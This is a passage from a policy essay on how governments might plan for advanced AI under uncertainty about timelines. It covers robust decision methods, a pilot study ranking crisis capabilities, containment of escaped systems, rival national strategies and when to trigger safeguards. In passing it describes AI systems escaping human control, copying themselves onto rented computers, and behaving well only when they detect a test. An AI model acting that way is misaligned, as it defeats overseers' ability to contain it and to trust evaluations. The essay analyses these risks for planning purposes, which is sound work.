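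Counting probability assignments instead of futures doesn't obviously help. Savage pointed out that someone who gives weights to several sets of probabilities can average them into one. The 65 per cent of votes for general capacity came from weighting every possible assignment equally, and those assignments average to a one-in-three chance for each of the three futures. A planner who relied on the 65 per cent would in effect accept a one-in-three chance of take-off, which many experts would reject.

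Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to the objection. Some philosophers hold that vague evidence calls for vague opinions, so none of the probability assignments in a planner's set is the correct one. If so, the weights on the assignments are not probabilities of being correct, and there is no reason to average them. But supporters of RDM often write as if the true probabilities exist and are merely unknown, which conflicts with this reply. The reply also fails when planners count futures instead of probability assignments, because exactly one future will happen. Analysts most often use RDM to count futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to answer for that use.

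A more practical reply is that testing many futures at least makes the assumptions visible. Lempert and colleagues give an example from American terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, the government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. When Congress debated renewing the scheme in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that, without the scheme, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

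RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack that caused more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. At almost any share above zero, the scheme saved taxpayers money. Members of Congress could see, without a precise probability, that the official estimate depended on one doubtful assumption about their own behaviour. Congress renewed the scheme, though that doesn't prove the analysis changed the vote.

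A Bayesian can fairly respond that analysts could have varied the same assumption in an ordinary expected-value calculation and shown how the answer changes with the probabilities. RDM makes this a central part of the work instead of an optional check at the end, which is a practical advantage but hardly a new theory of rational choice. RDM also can't reveal an assumption that everyone shares. If the insurer never considers that its supplier might go bankrupt, simulating more outages won't reveal that risk.

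The Bayesian objection seems right about the counts. Failing in 120 of 200 cases does not mean a 60 per cent chance of failure, and planners should not treat a drop to 25 cases as a measured reduction in risk. But the objection is much weaker against the conditions for failure. With trained staff and a ten-day outage, the insurer misses its target whenever more than 2,000 claims arrive each day, however many futures the analysts test on either side of 2,000. Managers can then ask how likely such a busy period is. That question is narrower than how AI will develop, and their own records may help to answer it.

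The two sides may also agree more about what to do than about why. A Bayesian who gives equal weight to both officials' views would average their probabilities to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. General capacity then has an expected value of 60, compared with 50 for the emergency programme and 48 for waiting. Much of the appeal of robust strategies may come from cases like this, in which maximising expected value would lead to the same choice once the planner accounted for the full range of opinion.

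Officials who refuse to average their opinions can still work out which probabilities would change their choice. If steady progress has a 20 per cent chance, general capacity has the highest expected value of the three original strategies whenever the chance of take-off is between 16 and 57 per cent. Officials who put the chance of take-off at 20 per cent and 50 per cent can therefore make the same choice, while one who puts it at 5 per cent has a clear reason to object.

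## Which choices hold up across very different futures?

"General capacity" did well in the comparison of strategies partly because it was left undefined. A government building it has to choose what to fund, and there is little evidence about which choices would help across many futures. Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and working contacts between institutions seem worth funding in most futures. But they may not be enough in the worst cases, and much of the remaining disagreement is about what people want from AI.

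An August 2026 pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues appears to be the only published attempt to derive a list systematically. They asked what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI crises, without estimating how likely each crisis was.

### Rating capabilities against crises

The researchers covered four kinds of crisis: loss of control, the use of AI to concentrate power, and biological and cyber threats that involve AI. To get a varied set of scenarios, they chose three either-or questions for each kind. For loss of control, they asked whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had already been improving itself. For biological threats, they asked whether anyone intended the harm, whether the user was authorized to use the AI that way, and how widespread access was. The answers to three such questions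 can combine in eight ways, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each combination. That would make 32 scenarios across the four kinds of crisis, but the paper puts the total at 28 in one place and 29 in another.

This makes it harder for one familiar threat to dominate, as terrorism did in the American planning scenarios of the 2000s. It also biases the scenarios toward severe ones, because the researchers chose the most severe story when several fitted the same combination.

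They defined a capability as an action paired with a target, and listed 65 of these pairs. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means cutting off an AI system that people are already using. Raters answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, about each capability in each scenario. Does the crisis create a need for the capability? Could a competent government put it in place during the crisis, without having prepared? Would the response fail without it? Raters also score from 1 to 3 how effective the capability would be and how much damage it would do as a side effect.

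For example, raters could assess an order for cloud companies to disconnect the model that copies itself onto rented computers. They might decide that the crisis creates a need for the order, that no law yet allows it, and that nothing else would work. They might score it 3 for effectiveness and 2 for side effects, because hospitals use the same data centres.

The researchers wrote each decision rule as a set of conditions and counted the share of scenarios in which a capability met all of them. If they had added up the scores instead, high effectiveness could have made up for terrible side effects.

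| Rule | The capability must | Would the cloud order pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Meet a need, be at least partly effective and avoid severe side effects | Yes |
| Decisive only | Be able to change the course of the crisis and avoid severe side effects | Yes |
| Do no harm | Be at least partly effective and cost only money and effort | No |
| Load-bearing | Have no substitute and be at least partly effective | Yes |
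| Worst case | Meet the load-bearing conditions in a crisis that threatens humanity's survival or long-term future | Only if the crisis is that severe |

### Coordination helps often, containment rarely but decisively

Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under nearly every decision rule. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. As a first step, it could name a lead institution in advance, which would take few resources.

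The rule that counts only decisive measures was the exception. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI was decisive in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability. This makes sense because a well-run emergency committee rarely ends a crisis, even though it helps in almost every one.

The researchers found four capabilities that were needed in crises that threaten humanity's survival but not in lesser global catastrophes. All four were forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. The list could change, because only seven scenarios fell into the most extreme group and the researchers had not yet rated the severity of the cyber scenarios.

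Loss of control was the most demanding kind of crisis. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated had no substitute, so a government that lacked any one of the 12 would fail. Even if it had all 12 and each worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole response would work only 28 per cent of the time. The rating method may exaggerate this problem, because raters assumed that the earlier measures that would normally support a capability were missing. A government with good early detection might need less from its later capabilities.

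Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities. Governments could improvise more of what they needed in biological and cyber crises than in crises involving loss of control or concentration of power. The gap between what the crisis demanded and what a government could improvise was 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber, compared with 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power.

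These numbers illustrate a method and are not a sound basis for a budget. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, without an outside panel of experts. Coordination might rank lower once somebody rates the other 52, and the researchers say they consider the specific order tentative.

The library is also limited because every scenario in it is a crisis. The researchers checked their scenarios against the British government's five futures for 2030 and found that each could happen in at least two of them. But most fitted Take-Off far better than Slow Burn, which was compatible with only about 14 per cent of the scenarios. Doing well in the pilot therefore shows that a capability is useful in many kinds of disaster, but not that it is worth having if AI causes no disaster.

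### Investments that don't depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues look for investments that would be worth making whether advanced AI arrives in 2030, in 2050, or through a technology quite unlike today's. They recommend that governments invest in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. They expect these investments to last because each one builds up institutions without depending on one technical design.

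Other policies make sense only if AI arrives early, or only if it arrives late. Strict safety requirements that take effect soon are based on an early date, while a labour ministry that waits to see how employment changes before it acts is assuming a later one. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state these assumptions openly.

This list comes from general reasoning and, unlike the pilot's results, has not been tested against a set of futures. But it overlaps with the pilot's findings on coordination, and with the call for rapid incident analysis that Smith and colleagues heard from players in the Robot Insurgency game. A harder test is to take each investment and look for a future in which it fails or makes things worse.

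| Investment | How it could fail | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | AI arrives before recruits finish training, or laboratories hire them away | Officials who hope for a laboratory job go easy on their future employer |
| Evaluation | Developers withhold access, or an AI system behaves well only when it detects a test | A pass persuades a government to allow wide use too soon |
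| Monitoring | The important progress happens inside a laboratory and outsiders see no sign of it | Evidence that one country is pulling ahead frightens its rival into a reckless move |
| International coordination | Relations break down before the forum agrees on anything | Governments put off measures that they could take alone |

Investing in evaluation is useful, but it can backfire if passing a test leads to much wider use. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones without ever failing a safe one. Of 100 models, four dangerous and 90 safe ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 4 per cent chance of being dangerous, down from 10 per cent before the test. But if a pass leads the government to let the model run ten times as many power stations and hospitals, the expected damage is about four times what it would have been with no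 test and the old restrictions.

The danger from monitoring is also realistic. In RAND's Two Moonshots games, players debated measures that could help American AI but undermine stability between the United States and China. Predd and colleagues found that how seriously players considered these measures depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. A monitoring agency that announces a rival's breakthrough may therefore push leaders towards steps that make a crisis worse, especially if it can't say how long the rival's lead will last.

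More seriously, a government could misuse the four containment capabilities. The pilot's raters are told to imagine a "good-faith government". That is a reasonable assumption when an AI system has escaped, but concentration of power is one of the study's four kinds of crisis, and in some versions the government would be the source of the danger. A legal power to switch off any data centre within an hour would help a responsible minister stop a runaway system, but it would also help a leader disable opponents' AI systems while keeping his own. Quick court review and automatic expiry might reduce that risk, though both could slow the response.

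If the investments on Sarma and colleagues' list fail, they mostly waste money, and officials can reduce the harm from them through careful design. That is a good reason to make these investments first, but they aren't safe in every future. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives between 2026 and 2029, many of the preparations they recommend may not mature in time. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and favour actions they can complete quickly.

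### Is support for innovation robust?

Sarma and colleagues also say that governments should support AI research, infrastructure and talent continuously, whatever they believe about when advanced AI will arrive. Research programmes take years to mature and computing facilities take years to build, so a government that stops and starts as forecasts change will waste money and may fall behind steadier competitors.

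The argument against stopping and starting is sound, but the case for continuous support assumes that faster AI progress at home is good. Sarma and colleagues treat American leadership in AI as a goal. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, instead favours a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until society finds a compelling reason to lift it, according to the summary in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He thinks that building such a system would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. Someone who shares that view has no reason to subsidise progress towards superintelligence in any year.

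Support for innovation can also change the arrival date, which the test for robustness treats as fixed. Suppose new subsidies bring advanced AI forward from 2033 to 2031. A safeguard due in 2032, which would have been ready in time without the subsidies, would then be a year late. Supporters can reply that if their country slows down, one with weaker safeguards might develop advanced AI first. This dispute is partly factual, because the likelihood of that outcome depends on how close the rival is and whether it would agree to slow down too.

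Both sides of the argument could support some parts of an innovation budget, such as scholarships for people who test AI systems or research on making software harder to attack. They would still disagree about tax breaks for the largest training runs, and a government that lists all of these under "innovation" hides that choice.

### Resilience

The broader strategies for advanced AI differ even more in what they assume.

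| Strategy | Main aim | What it assumes | When it could do badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Help society absorb harms that nobody predicted | AI spreads gradually and people stay in control | AI becomes uncontrollable quickly |
| AGI Rideout | Avoid a disastrous war on the way to AGI | Governments have little control over the pace, and the transition may be long | The main danger is the AI itself, or one country gains an unbeatable lead |
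| Plan A | Reach a good outcome that its authors describe in advance | The United States acts wisely and China accepts a deal that both sides can check | Talks fail, or AI arrives before inspectors are ready |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people and institutions keep control of it. They therefore want to strengthen society's defences where harm would occur. For example, better email filters and payment checks will protect people from convincing fraudulent emails written with AI, even when the criminals' model has no safeguards.

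They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer competition, open models and wide access to AI for defenders. They recognise that some of these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one appeared. Their strategy is therefore robust to many surprises if change is gradual, but parts of it depend on that assumption.

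Governments can value resilience for other reasons. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's strategy for competing in AI. A power grid that recovers from a failure in hours helps a country whether the cause was a foreign attack, a faulty AI model or a storm.

### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, focus on the danger that fear of losing the AI race will lead the United States and China into war. They want the United States to protect its AI industry from disruption and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, to keep as many options open as possible. They do not offer a way to win the race or slow it down.

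The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack could destroy its weapons, which gave it a reason to strike quickly in a crisis. By the late 1960s, both had weapons that would probably survive a first strike, so they could wait, and a misunderstanding was less likely to start a war. The authors hope for a similar change in AI, in which an American president who heard of a Chinese breakthrough would worry but would not have to respond immediately.

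In a RAND podcast (2026), Frelinger and Mueller compare the transition to advanced AI with shooting unmapped rapids, where the crew has limited control over the boat's speed and cannot see far ahead. The comparison is plausible for a government trying to steer an entire industry, but less obviously so for the few companies that train the largest models, which can decide to wait. A government that assumes it can't affect the pace may also miss a chance to do so. And a rival could mistake the new defences for preparations to attack, which would create some of the fear the strategy is meant to reduce.

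### Five problems that pull against each other

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND give a reason to distrust any strategy with a single aim. They list five ways in which AGI could threaten national security:

- a "wonder weapon" that gives one country a sudden and decisive military advantage
- slower shifts in economic, political and military power
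- non-experts who use AI to make weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems that act on their own and escape human control
- instability, as countries race towards AGI or fear that a rival will get there first

They warn that progress on one problem can set back progress on another. If the United States speeds up its research to get a wonder weapon first, its laboratories have less time to make sure they can control the result, and China has more reason to attack before the weapon is ready. Restricting models to a few trusted companies makes them harder for terrorists to use, but gives those companies more power.

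Officials can use the list to check a proposal for neglected problems. Rideout mainly addresses instability and wonder weapons, and helps less against an AI system that escapes its developer. Resilience helps against misuse, but open models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build. The list gives no way to weigh one problem against another, so two officials can complete the same check and still choose differently.

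### Plan A

Most of these strategies try to avoid bad outcomes. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, instead describes a good outcome and works out how to get there. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). It is a year-by-year story running to 2040 in which the United States makes only good choices and other countries behave as the forecasters expect.

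Its central step is an agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI together, designed so that neither has to trust the other. The two governments would control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides could inspect. The forecasters think this is feasible because few companies design or make the chips and the largest data centres are too big to hide. They estimate the governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

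The agreement would also last only a limited time. The forecasters estimate that a government that hid the other 1.5 per cent and used it for a secret military project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Arms-control deals often collapse. The New START treaty expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and methods would eventually let someone train dangerous AI on equipment that is easy to hide. The plan therefore aims to make use of the agreement within a decade or two.

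The plan depends heavily on the estimate of hidden chips. If inspectors found 95 per cent of chips instead of 98.5, the secret project would have more than three times as much computing power. If the time it needed fell in proportion, it would take a little over three years instead of a little over ten. The plan also has little margin if advanced AI arrives in 2028. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready, so work that began in October 2026 would finish between late 2027 and late 2028, even before allowing for negotiations.

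These objections would be serious if Plan A were a prediction, but its authors offer it as a wish list. Alexander suggests using it as a minimum standard, by asking whether a politician who proposes something else has an equally clear idea of where it leads. The forecasters have had to say what the capacities are for, which a government can avoid if it only lists useful ones.

Some actions would suit all three strategies, such as protecting infrastructure and training officials to understand AI. Others would not, because Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful models to be widely available, while Plan A depends on knowing where nearly all advanced chips are and what people run on them. No robust compromise satisfies both, because a government can't recall models once it has released them openly.

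### Are robust measures too weak for the worst case?

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander dismisses proposals to regulate a little more or a little less, or to react to events as they come. He thinks these will not be enough if AI develops as fast as he fears, and that governments can't react sensibly without knowing what they are aiming for. Much the same objection applies to any list of measures chosen because they help a little in most futures.

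A simple example shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose a government can fund only one of broad preparedness and specialised containment. It faces a 40 per cent chance of an ordinary AI crisis that would cause a loss of 10 units, and a 5 per cent chance of an extreme one that would cause a far larger loss. Broad preparedness would halve the ordinary loss but cut the extreme one by only 2 per cent. Containment would cut the extreme loss by 10 per cent and do nothing about the ordinary one. On average, containment prevents more loss if the extreme crisis would cause a loss of over 500 units, fifty times the ordinary one. A threat to humanity's survival is surely more than fifty times as bad as a major cyber attack, so containment is easily the better choice on these figures.

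The result depends on how well containment would work. If it cut the extreme loss by only 2 per cent, the government should always choose broad preparedness. The pilot gives some reason to expect a low figure, because a government that bought only three or four of the 12 indispensable capabilities might get no benefit from them in a loss-of-control crisis.

Strong measures can also do more damage in futures where they aren't needed. A strict international limit on computing power could delay medical research for years in a world where AI was never going to escape control. Wiblin's summary lists ways even the moratorium that Ord supports could backfire. For example, companies might keep collecting chips during the ban and then race ahead when it ended.

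Broad measures can also make stronger ones possible, which the example leaves out. A government can't enforce a limit on computing power without inspectors who know what to look for, and it can't negotiate one without contacts in the other country. But this is a good reason to fund broad measures only if somebody has worked out which strong measures the government might need. Otherwise it could fund everything near the top of the pilot's ranking, coordinate well in an emergency, and still have no way to shut down an AI system. It seems better to fund the broad measures first and keep a separate, short list of capabilities for the worst cases, which officials judge by whether the whole set would work.

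### The case for weighting early arrival

People who agree on a list of measures still have to decide which arrival dates to prepare for most. One common argument favours early dates because preparing too late could do much more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues describe both mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, dangerous systems could come into use without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid for inspectors and testing sooner than it needed to, though they would probably have been useful anyway.

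The case against preparation is that it can do harm beyond the money spent on it. Rules written too soon can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage open models, and prevent the use of AI for defence. Officials easily overlook these losses because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. The argument that preparing unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than being unprepared can also justify almost any amount of spending on almost any precaution, including one that wouldn't work, if the possible harm is large enough. That argument is more persuasive for funding a testing team than for adopting a rule that might cripple an industry.

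Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a different reason to concentrate on early dates. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each extra person makes more difference. He assumes that each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success, so one more researcher raises that chance ten times as much in a field of ten people as in a field of a hundred.

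He compared work for AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with work for AI that arrives "later", in the following five decades. The value of an extra unit of work on the soon case, divided by its value on the later case, is

(ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of how relevant today's work will be) × (total work on the later case ÷ total work on the soon case).

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave Cotton-Barratt estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on the soon case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later case, even though the researchers thought the soon case much less likely. Work done today can also attract more people to a field. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that this effect is strong, and work on the later case was then about 50% more valuable than work on the soon case. He thought the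 truth lay between the two models.

The estimates came from between five and eight colleagues and varied widely. For the last term in the first model, they ranged from 1.4 to 30. They are also out of date. "Soon" meant before about 2035, and many forecasters now think advanced AI is at least as likely to arrive by then as later. Raising the ratio of probabilities from 0.22 to 1 would make both models favour the soon case. But many more people now work on that case than in 2015, which reduces the value of adding another person.

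### A worked example

Suppose a planner considers three possible arrival dates for advanced AI. The planner weights each date by multiplying its probability by its "influence", which is how much good an extra unit of work would do if AI arrived then.

| Arrival | Probability | Influence | Probability × influence | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 41% |
| 2033 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.70 | 38% |
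| 2045 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 22% |

The least likely date, 2028, gets the most weight. The weights are a guide to spending, and a planner asked for a forecast should still give arrival in 2028 only a 25 per cent chance. If each doubling of the money spent on a date brings the same improvement, the best split of £100 million follows the weights, with about £41 million for 2028, £38 million for 2033 and the rest for 2045. If the returns never diminished, all of it should go to 2028.

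However, the influence figures don't apply to every project. A six-year project that starts in October 2026 ends in October 2032. If AI arrives in 2028, the project will have produced nothing by then, so its influence in that case is zero instead of three. That leaves the weights for 2033 and 2045, which total 1.10 out of 1.85, or 59 per cent. To be the better choice, the project has to do about 1.7 times as much good as a one-year project when it finishes in time. If it overruns by 18 months and misses the 2033 date too, only 22 per cent is left, and it has to do more than four times as much good.

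Short projects can also lose value, because a detailed plan for controlling today's models could be useless by 2045, when AI may work quite differently. For a one-year project of this kind, the 1.85 falls to 1.45, so the six-year project needs to do only about 1.3 times as much good to match it. Giving early arrival more weight therefore favours work that planners can finish early, but by less than it first appears.

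### Is influence really greatest when AI comes early?

The influence figures of 3, 2 and 1 are invented, and the direction they assume is open to dispute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. With more time, people concerned about AI can raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. But they may have less influence, because the field will be more crowded and the leading projects may have moved to governments or to China.

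Their answer depends on who is deciding. They think people who can already do useful work on preventing an AI takeover have the most influence if the date is near. Funders may do better to focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well within a year or two. If a funder's influence in the example were 1, 2 and 1, the weights would become 19, 52 and 30 per cent. For other goals, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, they favour futures more than ten years away.

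They also point out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Two of them made rough estimates that this future would be 29 and 54 per cent more valuable with a 2035 date than with a 2027 date. By these estimates, someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. The researchers call the note rough and say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. They also value the 2045 case less partly because they expect China to have more influence in it, which a planner in Beijing would probably not see as a drawback.

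### Broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that planners should stop trying to decide whether AI will arrive early or late. His median estimate for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from three years to a hundred. He thinks governments should do much more to prepare for early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk may have moved from hedging against early arrival to betting on it.

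Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, which reduces the book's expected value by roughly 20 per cent. Wiblin's summary puts the loss for a five-year project at between 20 and 50 per cent. Either loss is small if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative, but it matters much more when the two are close in value. Ord guesses that the possibility of early AI would change a person's best choice about half the time when that choice takes five to ten years to produce its benefits.

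If advanced AI arrives late, that would also change what work is useful. By 2035, different companies may lead the field, voters may have lost jobs to AI, and governments may consider laws that now seem impossible. A funder preparing for that date has less reason to tailor its work to today's politicians and more reason to train people or start institutions.

Fear of regret can distort these decisions. Someone who spends four years building an institute and then sees advanced AI arrive before it opens may feel foolish, but the choice could still have been right given what they knew. Anyone determined to avoid that feeling will choose only projects that produce results quickly.

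Ord compares the problem to a town beneath a volcano that could erupt within a year or not for a decade. The town needs an evacuation plan for an early eruption, but it should also start building earthworks that could divert the lava and would take years to finish. Wiblin reports that Ord would rather have people specialise, while governments and the wider field make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date. This requires funders to know what other funders are doing. If ten of them used the weights of 41, 38 and 22 per cent and each put its whole budget into the date with the highest weight, all ten would prepare for 2028 and none for 2033 or 2045.

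## When should a plan act, wait or change course?

The town beneath Ord's volcano can write its evacuation plan this year and leave the earthworks until geologists know more. But if the earthworks take ten years to build, waiting too long amounts to deciding against them. Planners for advanced AI face this choice with every measure that takes time to prepare. They can work out what they would lose by waiting, and decide in advance what evidence would make them act. In 2026 two leading laboratories had to apply rules they had set in advance, and one rewrote its rules before applying them.

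### What is waiting worth?

Economists use "option value" to mean the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Suppose a government can build a secure centre for testing AI systems for £60 million. The centre would be worth £160 million if AI advances quickly and £20 million if slowly, and officials think these outcomes are equally likely. Building now has an average net benefit of 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 20 − 60 = £30 million.

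Now suppose officials will know in a year which future they are in. If they wait, they will build only if AI is advancing quickly, and the late opening will reduce the benefit by £20 million. The average net benefit of waiting is 0.5 × (160 − 20 − 60) = £40 million. Waiting is better than building now, even though building now is also a good investment.

Waiting is worse if the delay costs more than £40 million. If the centre opened too late to test the first dangerous systems and lost £60 million of its value, waiting would be worth only £20 million. Officials would also lose by waiting if they learned nothing during the year and then built the centre anyway. A £20 million delay would then leave them £10 million worse off on average. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI-level systems emerge in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before anyone has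 settled the main disputes.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the prospect of new information is a reason to hold back from irreversible steps. For AI, that reasoning can count against waiting as well as against acting. A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, so it has a reason to delay even if it expects the release to do more good than harm. A government has a reason to delay spending on a specialised building because it can't recover most of the money, but if a dangerous system escapes while it waits, it can't undo that either.

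### A rule for acting

The simplest rule is to act when the probability of a harm, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, is greater than the cost of acting. A £10 million programme that would avoid a £400 million loss is worth funding if the chance of the loss is above 2.5 per cent, so an expert who puts that chance at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent can both support it.

The rule requires a more precise estimate of the avoidable loss. If the programme would prevent only a tenth of the £400 million loss, the threshold rises to 25 per cent and the same two experts disagree about whether to act. Planners for advanced AI often know little about how well a safeguard would work, so they may be disagreeing about its effectiveness when they seem to be disagreeing about probabilities.

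The rule also compares acting with never acting. A planner who can wait should act now only if

probability of the harm × cost of delay > probability of no harm × money wasted by acting needlessly.

In the testing centre example, "harm" means rapid progress, a delay costs £20 million and building needlessly wastes £40 million. Officials should therefore build now only if the chance of rapid progress is above 67 per cent. Building is better than never building if that chance is above 29 per cent, so between 29 and 67 per cent they should wait a year and look again. If a delay would cost £60 million, the threshold for building now falls to 40 per cent.

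### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Planners can also sequence their actions, starting some now and keeping others ready. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a method for this called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. Planners first agree on objectives and list the actions that might meet them. For each action, they find the conditions under which it would stop working. They then link the actions into pathways, so that they can switch to another action before one fails, and draw the pathways on a chart that looks like a metro map. Finally, they choose the first actions, protect the options they may need later, and decide which signposts to watch and what values should trigger a switch.

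Each action is adequate until a certain condition is reached, such as half a metre of sea-level rise, rather than until a set date. Planners need a forecast only to estimate when that condition will be reached. If the forecast changes, the dates on the chart move, but the order of the actions can stay the same.

The Environment Agency's plan for the Thames Estuary, drawn up before Haasnoot's paper appeared, works in much the same way. The Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates, has protected London from high tides since 1982. Planners tested ways of strengthening the city's defences against a wide range of sea levels, including an extreme rise of 2.7 metres by 2100. A simplified version of the main pathway follows.

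| Action | Stops being enough when | Signposts |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the river walls and the Barrier | Higher water leaves too little margin below the tops of the walls | Sea level, peak tides, condition of the walls |
| Raise the walls and keep the Barrier | The Barrier has to close too often to stay reliable, or can't hold back the highest tides | Closures per year, sea level |
| Replace or greatly improve the Barrier | The sea rises beyond the new design | Rate of sea-level rise |

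The agency intends to choose the long-term replacement by 2040 so that it can be working by 2070. Until then, it has to keep suitable land free, which costs far less than building early. It changed course when it updated the plan in 2023, moving the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

An AI regulator could draw a similar chart. The regulator might rely on developers' own tests until models can recognise when they are being tested, then send in outside evaluators with access to internal records, and then limit what developers may train if the evaluators can no longer judge the risk. But an AI regulator may have only months to respond, whereas London's planners allowed 30 years to replace a barrier and have long records of a sea that rises by millimetres a year.

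### How early should a trigger be?

A safeguard has a lead time, which is the time between the decision to build it and the day it works. A planner who waits until AI is dangerous before starting will be late by the whole lead time, so the trigger has to be at a lower level. If a capability doubles at regular intervals,

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−lead time ÷ doubling time).

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build. If the dangerous capability doubles every four months, it will double three times in that time, so the trigger for starting work must be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every seven months, it will double about 1.7 times, and the trigger can be set at about three-tenths.

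Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours, and the building work takes 12 months. The trigger for starting that work would be 21 hours if the time horizon doubles every four months, or 51 hours if it doubles every seven. METR's measurements become unreliable at 16 hours, so a regulator could not be sure whether a system had reached either trigger. If tests take place every three months and officials need a month to decide, the lead time could also grow from 12 months to 16. With four-month doubling, the trigger would then fall to about ten hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed in February 2026.

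Misjudging the pace of progress can also mistime a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard takes 12 months to build. A planner who expects the capability to double every seven months and sets the trigger at three-tenths will get only seven months' warning if it doubles every four, so the safeguard will be five months late. A planner who sets the trigger for four-month doubling will get 21 months' warning if doubling takes seven, so the safeguard will be ready nine months early.

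Planners can gain time by shortening the lead time instead of lowering the trigger. If a government spends early to recruit staff, draft the law and sign contracts, it might cut the remaining work from 12 months to four. If the level doubles every four months, the trigger then rises from one-eighth of the dangerous level to one-half, so the government can safely wait longer.

Anthropic tried to build a margin of this kind into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to the dangers of its models. The first version, from 2023, set a sixfold buffer between the scale of the models Anthropic tested and the scale at which danger might appear. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six,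 partly to avoid rushed work after a round of testing finished three days late. The longer interval may have produced better tests, but it also requires a larger buffer, because a capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six.

### False alarms and misses

A trigger based on a noisy measurement will sometimes go off too early or too late. In the winter of 2013–14 the Thames Barrier closed 50 times, which is about the most engineers think it can close in a year without becoming less reliable. Heavy rain upstream caused most of the closures, and the number fell again afterwards. A planner who had treated that one winter as a trigger for a new barrier would have been responding to a temporary rise in closures.

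Measurements of AI are noisy as well. Suppose that 95 per cent of measurements of a system's time horizon fall between half and twice its true value. If the trigger is set at 21 hours, a system that has just reached 21 hours has an even chance of measuring too low to set it off. To detect such a system 95 per cent of the time, the planner must lower the trigger to about 12 hours. If time horizons double every four months, the lower trigger will be set off, on average, about three months before a system reaches 21 hours.

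How far to lower the trigger depends on the cost of each mistake. If a false alarm costs £20 million and a miss costs £400 million, a planner should respond whenever the chance of real danger is above 20 ÷ 420, or about 5 per cent. The planner could accept up to 20 false alarms for every real one, because together they would cost no more than one miss.

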